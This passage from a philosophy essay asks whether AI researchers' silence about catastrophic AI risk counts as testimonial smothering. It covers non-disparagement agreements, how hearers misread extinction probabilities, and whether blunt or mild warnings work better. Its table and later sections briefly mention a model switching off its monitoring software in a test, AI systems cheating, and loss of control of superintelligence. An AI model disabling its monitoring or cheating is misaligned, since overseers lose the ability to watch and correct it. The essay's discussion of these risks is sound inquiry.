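The two fears can coincide, however. Mohamed takes the relevant harm to be harm to the speaker, and Dotson's wording doesn't specify who must suffer it. Suppose the applicant says that AI could kill everyone, and the committee thinks she expects robots to wake up and hate people. If it rejects her as a crank, she misses out on the job because of a false belief about her view. This was an easy mistake to make in 2014, so the science-fiction misreading satisfies the condition fairly well.

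Hearers might also think that the speaker is advertising. The committee could have thought the applicant was promising human-level AI soon to attract grants, as earlier researchers had. The employee's hearers could take her warning as praise for how powerful her former company's products are. Critics did make that charge against lab staff in 2026. It would be an odd way to interpret someone who had just called the company reckless, but people who did so might ignore a real danger.

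A third possible belief is that one's own country must build the technology first. A minister might accept everything the employee says about how powerful AI will become, and conclude that his government must have it before its rivals do. If nobody can control such a system, his conclusion is false and could do enormous harm. He resembles the hearers in Crenshaw's example, who believe a woman's report of violence and then draw a damaging conclusion that she never intended. But he may not have misunderstood the employee, since he may have considered reasons to think a rival's system would be worse. Joly Chock and Matheson can include his case more easily, because they define smothering by the reasonable risk that an audience will misunderstand *or misapply* the testimony. The risk of encouraging an arms race matters mainly to people who address governments, since audiences such as hiring committees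 are unlikely to start one.

Warman would widen the condition to include how hearers feel and behave, and he acknowledges that this extends Dotson's account. The patients he writes about fear a doctor's contempt as well as the doctor's mistaken beliefs. One woman also expected worse beatings if her abuser found out, and some immigrants feared deportation. A doctor who understood the patient correctly could still set off some of these consequences.

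With his extension, a career penalty counts even if the committee understood the applicant, and so does a colleague's contempt. The employee's lost equity would probably count too, because the company would be responding to what she said. But almost any reprisal would then count. A thief who says nothing to the police because they would arrest him also fears how his hearers will behave. To exclude him, we have to rely on the conditions about incompetence and ignorance.

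### An audience that has failed and one that might

Dotson requires the audience to have demonstrated its incompetence to the speaker. Suppose that over lunch before the interview, a member of the committee brings up Stephen Hawking's recent warning about AI and asks the applicant, laughing, whether her programs are planning to murder him. Harvin heard a similar question in the library. The committee member treats the matter as obviously silly and gives no sign that he might have missed something. His joke doesn't show that the rest of the committee is incompetent, but he has a vote on her application.

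Suppose that nobody at lunch mentions the subject. The applicant has only heard that talking about it is bad for a career, and she has read the 2009 AAAI panel's sceptical report. This case does not meet Dotson's conditions, either as written or as Mohamed reads them.

Warman thinks this is too strict, and reports Beecroft's argument, from an unpublished paper, that speakers can reasonably expect an audience to be incompetent, particularly when public discourse about the subject is unjust or the hearer's social identity makes incompetence likely. If so, an audience can smother testimony merely by failing to show that it is competent, and someone with risky things to say may reasonably wait for reassurance. Warman supports this with a survey of abused women, half of whom said that posters or brochures in the clinic were enough to reassure them that they could disclose.

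Beecroft's amendment is convincing for these patients. Many women who disclose abuse are disbelieved or blamed, and it would be perverse to make each patient wait for her own doctor to fail her before her silence counts as smothering. The amendment helps the applicant less. Films had made a misunderstanding likely, but it is hard to call them an injustice to AI researchers. She may also have been wrong about the committee, since the senior researchers in Müller and Bostrom's survey did not, on average, dismiss the risk. A reasonable expectation can still be false, but the less evidence we require from the speaker, the more the diagnosis depends on her opinion of her hearers.

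That opinion may itself be a prejudice. Calder's *‘Testimonial Throttling’ and Epistemic Injustice* describes speakers who cut what they say because they are biased against their audience. In his example, an adviser at a job centre gives a white man detailed guidance on promising industries and interviews, but gives a Black woman with the same qualifications a few pamphlets because he assumes she is lazy and stupid. An AI researcher would be doing something similar if she discussed the danger with colleagues but never with the department's cleaners, because she assumed they couldn't follow. She might sincerely describe the cleaners as an incompetent audience.

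The employee's audience is the public, which has not heard her criticism and so has had no chance to misunderstand it. When Piper described OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, readers evidently understood the problem well enough for the company to change course within days. In September 2026, however, some newspapers gave a shorter period than Hubinger's estimate covered. A lab employee who saw those reports could fairly say that part of the press had shown incompetence. But the employee who signed in 2024 would have kept quiet before any audience, and the company would have had more reason to enforce the agreement as people understood her criticism better.

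### Was the ignorance predictable, and whom did it harm?

Among AI researchers in 2014, ignorance of the arguments for catastrophic risk was fairly predictable. Krueger found that his colleagues often didn't know them, and few had a professional reason to learn them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's idea of a "shared reality bias" offers one explanation of how intelligent people come to share such a gap. According to McWilliams's summary in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, people who deal mainly with one another converge on a view of the world, and what outsiders tell them may then make no sense to them. This can happen without anyone being at fault. Anderson has socially advantaged groups in mind, but a university department could develop the same bias about a technical subject.

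A widely believed myth can produce the same result. Vince (2018), in *Testimonial smothering and pornography*, treats myths about rape as a form of pernicious ignorance and uses them to explain why some women do not report assaults. People who believe a myth already think they know what the speaker means, so they don't notice that they have misunderstood her. A hiring committee that associates AI risk with a robot uprising could misunderstand a worry about AI in the same way. Trained professionals can believe myths too. In a study that Warman cites, 92 per cent of 275 nurses thought that middle- and upper-class women were unlikely to experience domestic violence.

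A committee member who had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and rejected its argument would not have had this kind of gap. He might still have been wrong, but if being wrong about an open question counted as pernicious ignorance, the losing side in every scientific dispute would be perniciously ignorant. A fairer test is whether he could have stated the argument accurately before dismissing it. If he couldn't, he was ignorant of what the applicant thinks, whether or not she is right about the danger.

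The clearest harm is to the applicant, who has to hide her main research interest from the people she wants to work with. Her future students may lose a chance to hear about the question, and if the danger is real, neglecting it could harm everybody. However, the ignorance must also be part of why she keeps quiet. Warman admits that this is hard to show even for patients, whose fears researchers have recorded in interviews. It is harder still for worried academics in 2014, because few of them have described hiding a worry.

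Because the employee stays silent, regulators and former colleagues don't learn what she knew. Their ignorance is predictable and may well be harmful, but Dotson is concerned with ignorance that causes a speaker to be silent.

### Must the speaker belong to an oppressed group?

Even if the applicant who heard the joke at lunch meets every condition, some philosophers would hesitate to say that she smothered her testimony. The abstract of Dotson's *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* says her account is meant to distinguish the ways "members of oppressed groups" are silenced, and refers to testimony "from oppressed positions in society". Calder interprets smothering as a response to an audience's possible bias against the speaker's group.

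On this narrow reading, most AI researchers don't qualify as smothered. The applicant could change her topic or take a well-paid job in industry, and people would still believe her about everything else. She doesn't face the kind of prejudice Fricker describes, which follows a person into every part of life. The woman in Crenshaw's example has far more at stake. The term "smothering" becomes less useful for describing what happens to that woman if it also covers a computer scientist's tact at an interview.

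McWilliams points out that Black women, among them Sojourner Truth in 1867 and Anna Julia Cooper in 1892, were describing this kind of silencing long before philosophers coined the present terms. She warns against writing as though the subject began with Fricker. Using the idea mainly on behalf of prosperous engineers could add to the neglect of these women's work.

The narrow reading still includes some AI researchers. If the applicant were a Black woman, the committee might dismiss her fear partly because of a stereotype about who is rational, and it might listen more patiently to a white man with the same fear.

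The broad reading relies on the conditions as Dotson wrote them, which don't mention oppression. The philosopher Case (2020), in *Political Conviction and Epistemic Injustice*, argues that conservative and libertarian academics can suffer epistemic injustice without any history of oppression. He imagines two altered versions of *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In one, Tom Robinson is a white communist facing a jury that thinks communism is evil. In the other, he is Black, but Africans came to the United States as ordinary immigrants and met only sporadic bigotry. Case thinks the jury wrongs Robinson in both versions as it does in the novel. If he is right, epistemic injustice can occur without a history of oppression, though such a history may make it more common and more severe.

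Some of his evidence concerns hiring, which makes it relevant to the applicant. Case reports that in one survey of social and personality psychologists, 37.5 per cent said they would choose a liberal over an equally qualified conservative. In another study, 46 per cent of 153 conservative academics had censored themselves in at least one of several ways, such as leaving revealing information off a CV. He also quotes the sociologist Arthur Sakamoto, who said a leading journal's review process had forced him and a junior co-author to conclude that Asian Americans faced discrimination. Sakamoto did not think their evidence supported this, but his co-author needed the publication to get tenure.

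By Sakamoto's own account, though, the reviewers seem to have understood the original conclusion and disliked it. They may have been biased, but that doesn't necessarily make them incompetent hearers, and the authors gave way for the sake of a career. Case argues mainly that unfairly refusing to treat someone as a reasonable person to talk to is a form of pernicious ignorance. He says less about whether the hearers misunderstood the speaker. He is also willing to call some political self-censorship a "related form" of injustice if it doesn't quite meet Dotson's stipulations.

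Smith (2025), in *A Flock of Dodos and the Battle Against the Zombies*, argues that scientists can suffer an epistemic injustice when people wrongly downgrade their authority on matters within their expertise. Smith has science deniers and pseudoscientists in mind, and holds that a scientist's authority can come only from the consensus and collective knowledge of a scientific community. This account suits a climate scientist whom the public disbelieves, but it fits the applicant poorly, because the applicant's hearers were also experts and the worry had no consensus behind it in 2014.

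How far to extend such concepts is partly a matter of judgement, and McWilliams accepts that people can reasonably disagree about when broadening a concept changes the subject. She reports that Dotson criticised Fricker's categories for leaving no room for other forms of epistemic injustice, but also advised against stretching them into a catch-all. Following the same advice for smothering, we can say that the applicant's silence has the structure Dotson described without implying that it is as serious as the silence in Dotson's own examples. That seems better than refusing the comparison, because the applicant's situation does resemble Harvin's conversation.

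### Judging the applicant and the employee

On the broad reading, the applicant who heard the joke at lunch probably smothered her testimony, provided she expected the committee to misunderstand her. But if she would also have hidden her worry from a committee that understood it, because that committee might still have preferred another candidate, her silence was strategic reticence. The case of the applicant who heard nothing at lunch counts as smothering only if we also accept Beecroft's amendment. She had so little evidence about her particular hearers that ordinary caution explains her silence at least as well as smothering does.

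On either reading, the employee did not smother her testimony. She cut it to keep her equity, not to fit what her audience could understand. The pressure came from her former company, which was not the audience she wanted to reach.

Emerick's wider concept of silencing describes her better. *The Violence of Silencing* defines it as preventing someone from communicating, and the definition requires neither pernicious ignorance nor any failure by the hearers. Making communication harder or riskier can be enough, as when a state discourages people from voting by making it harder. One of Emerick's examples is a company that fires an employee for circulating a memo against affirmative action. The company has not silenced that employee, who got the message out, but it has silenced colleagues who now know they could be fired for a similar memo. By the same reasoning, OpenAI did not silence Kokotajlo,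 who refused to sign, but it did silence people who signed and would otherwise have spoken.

Silencing in this sense is sometimes justified. Emerick's examples include the rules that stop doctors from revealing patients' secrets, and even hanging up on a telemarketer. So we need other reasons to think that the company wronged the employee. The equity was already hers, the promise lasted for life, and it covered true criticism that revealed no secrets. None of these objections depends on a hearer being incompetent.

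A company can end this kind of silence by releasing former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, as OpenAI mostly did in 2024. If a former employee still said nothing because she had seen newspapers misreport her colleagues' estimates of AI risk and expected them to misreport hers, her silence would be much closer to testimonial smothering.

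## Can a speculative claim be smothered?

The applicant who hid her worry from a hiring committee in 2014 did not know that AI would cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows it now. Dotson's speakers usually know what they are withholding, often from experience. The woman in Crenshaw's example has lived with the violence she keeps quiet about, and Warman's patients withhold facts about their own lives. If an audience fails a speaker by not recognising her as someone who knows, it is hard to see how it could fail a speaker who doesn't know.

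People who worry about AI make several kinds of claim and know some of them much better than others, so the difficulty is smaller than it looks.

| What a researcher might withhold | Example | A likely misunderstanding | A reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| An observation | "In our test, the model switched off its monitoring software." | The model woke up and wanted to escape. | Did its instructions allow this, and does it happen again if the team repeats the test? |
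| A claim about the field | "Nobody has an adequate plan for controlling superintelligence." | The labs do no safety work. | A method already under study might be enough. |
| A probability | "I put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent." | AI will kill everyone, or nobody has any idea. | No tested method produced the number. |
| A flat prediction | "AI will kill us all." | Today's chatbots are about to attack. | Nobody can know this. |

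The conference speaker would not write the last sentence herself, because she thinks humanity will probably survive. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes it from the posters of the activist group Stop AI.

She can know what the model did by running the test and reading the logs. She has to be careful to report only the event, as in "the model switched off its monitoring software", because "the model tried to hide from us" adds a theory about why it happened. A colleague can reasonably ask how often it happened. But if he replies that a language model only predicts words and so can't have done it, he is using a theory to deny something she saw, and he doesn't seem to notice that the event might count against the theory.

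The claim about the field is harder to know because it is negative. The speaker needs reason to think she would have heard of an adequate plan if one existed. Hubinger was very well placed to say that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, but less well placed to speak for competitors, who may keep their best work secret. Experts can also dispute what counts as adequate. Someone can also accept the claim but doubt that it matters. Swoboda and colleagues quote Melanie Mitchell as not believing that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. If Mitchell is right, the lack of a plan is much less alarming. Her doubt doesn't show incompetence, because she has understood the worry and rejected one of its premises.

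### What a speaker needs in order to assert something

Many philosophers think assertion has a rule. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006) gives a version in which a person correctly asserts something only if she knows it, or represents herself as knowing it. Peter Unger introduced this knowledge norm in 1975, and Timothy Williamson developed it.

Its defenders often point to lotteries. A man who holds one ticket in a million will almost certainly lose. But if a friend tells him before the draw, "Your ticket will lose", he can fairly object that she doesn't know that. She should have said that it almost certainly will. By the same rule, even someone who is 95 per cent sure that AI will kill everyone should not flatly assert it.

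Some philosophers prefer a weaker rule that requires only reasonable belief. This might allow a convinced pessimist to make the flat prediction, but it wouldn't change the conference speaker's case. She doesn't believe the prediction, so she isn't withholding anything when she leaves it out of her talk.

A speaker who lacks knowledge can still hedge. The Encyclopedia distinguishes ordinary assertions from "guarded" ones, such as "I am pretty sure that p". An estimate of one in ten is also a guarded assertion. By guarding a claim, the speaker risks less blame if she turns out to be wrong, and still tells the hearer something useful.

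### Is a probability about the world or about the speaker?

One answer is that the speaker is only reporting how confident she feels. She knows how confident she feels, so she easily satisfies the knowledge norm, and a hearer could reject her report only by doubting her sincerity or self-knowledge. But the hearer would learn something about her and little about AI. Véliz thinks this is roughly our situation. In a passage that The Irish Times quotes, she writes that predictions about AI catastrophe vary so widely because "we are clueless", which suggests that we can learn little about the world from them.

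This answer makes disagreement hard to explain. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views of AI risk. The concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptical participants, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. If each group were only describing its own confidence, both could be right, as when one person is hungry and another isn't. But they were plainly disagreeing about AI. The conference speaker would also lower her estimate if she found that a faulty script had produced her most worrying test results. She wouldn't need such evidence if she were only reporting a feeling.

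The most natural interpretation is that she is saying how strongly the evidence she has seen supports a conclusion. She is probably not claiming to have measured an objective chance, like the chance that a die lands on six. Her estimate is therefore testimony about the world, although it depends on her judgement. She can have good or bad reasons for it even if she doesn't know that 10 per cent is the right number, and a hearer can question those reasons without accusing her of lying.

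### Wronging someone who does not know

Fricker defined epistemic injustice as a wrong done to someone as a knower. Gerken argues in *Pragmatic Encroachment and the Challenge from Epistemic Injustice* that this definition is too narrow. He imagines Zama, a marine biologist whose research gives her significant but inconclusive evidence that feeding Zambezi sharks does not make them more aggressive towards people. She doesn't know that this is true, but her grounds are as good as anyone's. People ignore her in public debates because she is a Black woman of the Zulu tribe.

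Zama surely suffers an injustice, and it would be strange if that depended on her having finished her research. Gerken therefore describes the victim as wronged in her capacity as an "epistemic subject", a term that covers people who form reasonable beliefs from evidence as well as people who know. Joly Chock and Matheson find this persuasive, and Gerken notes that Fricker has moved towards the same view.

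A researcher can thus suffer an epistemic injustice over a claim that she doesn't know to be true. In the kind of case Gerken examines, people systematically treat her grounds as weaker than they are because of something unjust, such as a prejudice or stereotype. A low opinion of her evidence is not an injustice by itself. Gerken thinks smothering can fit this pattern when a history of such misjudgements causes the silence. The people who ignore Zama underrate her because of her race and sex. Whether an audience underrates the conference speaker depends first on how good her grounds are, and her grounds for the 10 per cent estimate may be poor.

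### The objection that nobody has special knowledge

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think all such estimates are poorly grounded. They argued this in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They reprinted it in September 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and in a preface they judged current estimates "no more rigorous" than those of 2024.

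If two people announced an 80 per cent chance that aliens would land within ten years, they point out, everyone would ask for evidence. They consider three ways in which a forecaster could justify a number:

- Past cases: insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction through AI has no similar cases, and comparisons with extinct animals or the industrial revolution reveal nothing about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.
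- Theory: scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can model the relation between size and frequency. Nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics.
- Judgement: what remains, in their phrase, is "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while half the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent or less. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, and few changed their minds.

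A good record of other predictions doesn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but such events almost never happen, so the mistake barely affects her score. To be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would get the better score, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

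They conclude that people who forecast extinction have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches more credible than anyone else's. If so, a hearer who gives no weight to the conference speaker's estimate has not underrated her, so on Gerken's account he has not wronged her.

The forecaster Philip Tetlock is involved in a project that could be a partial remedy, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which Harford (2026) describes in *The problem with P(doom)*. It includes forecasts of much smaller AI disasters, starting at the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. Such losses are observable, so people can see when the forecasts fail, and the forecasts may also be informative about larger risks. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that skill at predicting a billion-pound accident might not carry over to predicting extinction.

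### How far inside evidence reaches

Lab employees do have special evidence of the first two kinds in the table. They see unreleased models in tests, and they know their employers' plans. Even some hearers who dismiss the probabilities accept this. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares the numbers to late-night dorm talk, but takes seriously the warnings that AI systems often do things their makers did not intend, including cheating.

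Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate their conclusion if they mean it to cover employees who have seen such behaviour. They show that nobody can check the number, but not that everyone's evidence is equally good. But these employees have less of an advantage in predicting extinction than in interpreting a test result. For the fault to cause extinction, someone must build far more capable systems, the fault must persist in them, those systems must be able to kill everyone, and people must fail to stop them. A lab employee learns something about the first two steps from her work, but much less about epidemics or governments. Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, complains that most worried insiders know very little about the fields where they expect the catastrophe to start.

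Inside evidence would have to be strong to move a sceptical hearer far. Suppose he puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 1 per cent, then learns of a test result that is twice as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is otherwise. He should raise his estimate to about 2 per cent. To reach 10 per cent, he would need evidence eleven times as likely if catastrophe is coming. A handful of strange test results might together be that strong, but only if they are largely independent and would be surprising if AI were going to turn out well.

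The opposite mistake is to trust insiders about everything. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that much of the coverage in September 2026 assumed that people who build AI must know best whether it will end humanity. They deserve credit for what they know about building AI, but this assumption gives them too much credit about extinction. Williams (2026) argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that it would still be wrong to dismiss people who expect superintelligence soon as charlatans, since they include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records. That is a good reason to hear their arguments, but not to adopt their estimates.

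Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their objection to public policy, because governments owe citizens reasons that citizens can examine. They don't object to academic forecasting, and in the new preface they say they are not trying to stop safety advocates from talking in probabilities. So they are not asking the conference speaker to delete her sentence. Much of their argument also applies to precise low estimates, since the sceptics' 0.12 per cent isn't based on similar past cases either. They do, however, give reasons to suspect that estimates are too high. One is that people who expect AI to change the world tend to become AI researchers.

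### How hearers mistake a 10 per cent estimate

Suppose engineers tell a town council that a bridge has a one in ten chance of collapsing this year. The council closes it, although it will probably stand. Councillors who mistook the estimate for a prediction of collapse would call the engineers alarmists if the bridge was still standing in January. The council might also have mistaken the estimate for an admission that the engineers didn't know, and left the bridge open until someone knew whether it would collapse.

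A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent can expect to be misunderstood in two ways. In a BBC interview in September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton called an estimate of about that size "not unreasonable". The interviewer answered "Wow. Oh my god", according to Prospect. Harford reports that Hinton also said "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Viewers could think that Hinton had measured the danger if they remembered only the first remark, or that he had nothing to say about it if they remembered only the second.

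Hearers may lose the qualification even if they listen carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the argument that qualified beliefs are hard to store, use and update, which suggests that many people will round 10 per cent up to "they think we're going to die" or down to "they're guessing". Hearers may also forget what the number covers. In November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that problems with AI would stop people from living normally within a year. He included collateral damage, such as a major war, as well as death and enslavement. Repeating this as a 20 per cent chance of being dead by next autumn changes the claim.

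Speakers cause some of this confusion themselves when they use a number mainly to express great uncertainty, as Irving did with his 50 per cent. A hearer who takes such a number as an admission of ignorance is partly right. A competent hearer would ask what the speaker means by it.

### Which of the four can a researcher smother?

A researcher can smother an observation as fully as Dotson's speakers do if her audience meets the conditions about incompetence and ignorance. She knows what she saw, and listeners could easily mistake her account for a story about a machine becoming conscious. She can also smother a claim about the field if she is well placed to know it. In practice, a lab employee may instead withhold either because her duty of confidentiality covers the test or the plan.

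Whether the conference speaker smothers her probability estimate by deleting it depends largely on how she expects the audience to respond. If she deletes it because this audience has already shown that it treats such numbers as prophecies, she may have smothered it, even though she doesn't know the number is right. If she expects people to understand her and object, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that the number has no sound method behind it, she is avoiding a fair criticism.

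A flat prediction is the hardest kind of claim to smother. Hearers normally understand "AI will kill us all" but don't believe it. The Encyclopedia points out that people dismiss starkly implausible statements, such as a report of a July snowstorm in Miami Beach, and that speakers know this and seldom make them. The comparison is imperfect, because people know a lot about Miami's weather and very little about superintelligence, so their sense of what is absurd may be a poor guide to claims about AI. But nobody knows that the prediction is true, and a hearer who rejects it for that reason is not incompetent.

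Conditional predictions are easier to smother. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently. A listener who misses the "if" will think he predicted disaster whatever anyone does, when he was describing an outcome people could still avoid. A researcher who cut a similar sentence from her talk because she had repeatedly seen an audience make that mistake could fairly claim to have smothered it.

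## Is it better to state the worry plainly or softly?

The conference speaker who deleted her sentence about extinction could have said instead that the long-term effects of these systems deserve more study, which she also believes and which would have alarmed nobody. People who share her worry disagree about whether the plain sentence or the milder one would do more good. Coxon complained that lab executives soften their fears for the press, but people with no company to protect soften theirs too, because they think mild wording works better.

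### The case for mild wording

Effective altruists often discuss this choice in terms of "weirdness points", an idea from Hurford's (2014) *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely*. People take strange opinions less seriously, and a speaker who seems strange in one way soon seems strange in others. Hurford therefore treats listeners' patience as limited. Someone who urges her friends to give away half their income, become vegan, sign up to have their bodies frozen and support open borders will meet a lot of resistance, but she might succeed with just one of these. He also recommends arguing for more ordinary policies that are almost as good, and making a small request before a large one.

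Hurford suggested that effective altruists might leave AI risk to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that had long warned about it, and that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers organisation, might not talk about it much. He admitted his evidence was not strong. In 2022 he wrote that readers had taken the post more seriously than he wanted, and that he was unsure whether it had done more good than harm. By then he thought the movement could be weird without doing itself serious harm, and that weirdness had helped bring attention to AI risk.

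Readers also doubted that the supply of points is fixed. Some influential people, such as the investor Peter Thiel, look for opinions that almost nobody shares, so an unusual belief can attract their attention. Another reader said the idea had made her more afraid to do anything, because she came to think her oddness harmed the movement. Advice like Hurford's can increase self-silencing among people who already worry too much about what others think.

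The argument for stating the worry softly is stronger for people who advise governments. An adviser who tells a minister at their first meeting that AI may kill everyone might not get a second meeting. If she starts with fraud or biological weapons and turns out to be right, he may trust her later on a stranger subject. She also risks crying wolf, which Critch and Krueger listed among the ways discussion of extinction could break down. If she tells legislators in 2026 that superintelligence could kill them within three years, they may not listen to her in 2030, even though she said only that it could happen.

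This strategy works only if she eventually raises the worry. An adviser who spends five years on deepfakes may become known as an expert on them, and when she does bring up extinction, the minister may wonder why she never mentioned it before.

### The case for plain wording

Leahy and Alfour (2023), in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, attack a line of reasoning they had heard from many people in AI safety. These people thought that stopping progress towards human-level AI would be best but was infeasible. They believed that asking for it would make politicians take their feasible proposals less seriously, so they kept quiet about it while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Alfour call this lying because it predictably leads others to false beliefs.

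Leahy and Alfour's strategic argument does not depend on that word. When they asked for a halt, people told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed, and pointed to prominent members who publicly supported responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to strengthen its safeguards as its models become more dangerous. If some of those members privately wanted a halt, their tact made Leahy and Alfour look like extremists. In Granovetter's terms, each person who speaks mildly means one fewer person is seen speaking bluntly, so those with high thresholds, who need to see many others do it first, keep waiting.

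But some of the people Leahy and Alfour accused were not hiding anything. The safety researcher Paul Christiano, whom they singled out for "the loudest silence", replied that he often said the risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Another commenter thought that a regulator could reduce the risk to below 5 per cent by requiring well-designed scaling policies, and someone who believes that isn't secretly wishing for a halt. One reader, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared people who would prefer a halt but argue for less to a campaigner who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but argues for $15 because it could pass. She misleads people only if she hides that she would prefer $20.

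Nate Soares, MIRI's president, makes a more optimistic case for candour in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He claims that listeners copy the speaker's attitude, so they treat a worry as shameful if she seems ashamed of it and are more likely to take it seriously if she presents the danger as obvious and serious.

Soares describes a dinner with an elected official where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest claim was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official answered that he was more worried that AI could start improving itself and wipe out humanity, perhaps beginning within three years. The guests had softened their testimony unnecessarily. One commenter objected that the story shows which beliefs some officials will accept, but not how to express them. It is also only one dinner, and Soares says he cannot share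 the details of others like it.

His other evidence is the response to the book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five praised it strongly. This surprised him, but people who dislike a book can decline to endorse it. Most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none had agreed to do so in public. So Soares may be right that politicians will listen to blunt warnings, although these politicians evidently still thought it risky to repeat them publicly.

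### What one failed bill can show

Soares and a friend drew opposite lessons from SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to talk explicitly about extinction. The friend, who helped write the bill, thought the veto proved Soares wrong, because a slightly milder bill might have become law. Soares thought the bill was already too mild. He noted that critics such as Senator Ted Cruz discussed it as ordinary regulation of a promising industry. He also thought it looked suspicious to warn that everyone might die and then ask for annual reports.

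He understates what SB 1047 would have required. The Nation (2024) reported that developers would have had to be able to shut down their largest models and give "reasonable assurance" that the models would not cause catastrophic harm, such as $500 million in damage. Plain speech also helped start the bill. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, someone explained AI risk directly to a state senator, who took it to heart and looked for a way to help.

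Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations. The two friends may also have wanted different things. Suppose an adviser can persuade 60 of 100 legislators to back a modest law if she words her worry mildly, but only 5 learn that she fears extinction. If she states it bluntly, 40 back the law and 80 learn of her fear. Mild wording is better if the law would do much to reduce the risk. If it would do little, she might reasonably accept its defeat in exchange for a better-informed legislature.

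### Candour with less alarm

Several of Soares's readers accepted his advice about candour but not his opinion of the danger. One agreed that people should not sound ashamed, but did not believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. This reader recommended making a claim one can defend without embarrassment, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another put the chance of disaster closer to 25 per cent and thought a badly designed halt could make matters worse, so it would not have been honest for that reader to say simply that "this should stop".

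Two honest people can therefore both speak plainly and sound quite different. Soares is being candid when he tells a listener that AI is her most likely cause of death, but the conference speaker, whose estimate is one in ten, would be exaggerating if she said the same.

A third reader objected to presenting a disputed belief as obvious. Listeners who don't find it obvious may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and feel less free to ask why she believes it. Soares answered that nobody should pretend to find something obvious. He mainly wanted people who already agree that the race is reckless to stop getting lost in disputes over whether the risk is 25 or 90 per cent. That is good advice for them, but an official deciding how much to spend on the problem would probably still want to know how large the risk is.

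### Blunt briefings in Parliament

The best evidence from politics comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that tells legislators directly about the risk of extinction. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 first meetings in the United Kingdom between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 with legislators and 14 with staff only. ControlAI asked the legislators to support a statement that begins by mentioning "the risk of extinction from AI". The first staffers and MPs who read it warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026.

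lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a co-written assessment, counts 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, about 9 per cent of all UK parliamentarians. Among those who had not already given their support when they met ControlAI, about 48.5 per cent went on to sign. The assessment compares the group with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or roughly 45 a year, while ControlAI gained supporters about twice as fast. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, won 87 MPs in a single year, but on a subject that was already popular. The assessment's authors belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI, and they say so.

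These figures refute the prediction that nobody would sign. They are weaker evidence that blunt wording works better than mild wording, because no campaign made the same request in milder terms. The statement is also less blunt than the briefings. It reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called preventing extinction a priority, then calls for binding regulation. An MP can sign it without saying that she thinks a catastrophe is likely.

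García Martínez's account also suggests that early reactions are a poor guide to whether candour works. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win, and after 40 or 50 the campaign began to spread by itself, much as Granovetter's model predicts. A campaigner who gave up after five refusals would have concluded that candour fails. But García Martínez acknowledges that deepfakes and the visible speed of AI development also made legislators more interested. Nearer harms thus helped people listen to a warning about extinction, which is roughly what advocates of building trust on nearer risks would expect.

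It is harder to tell whether blunt speakers lose access to people with more power. lgonza found about one documented ministerial meeting for ControlAI, compared with at least 530 for the AI industry and its supporters. This doesn't show that ministers avoided ControlAI, because the group concentrated on backbenchers, and it did brief the prime minister's office. But an adviser who softens her words to keep seeing a minister can fairly reply that ControlAI mostly tried bluntness on a different audience. The support it won has also not yet led to a law. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted, but bills of this kind very rarely pass.

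### A talk at Harvard

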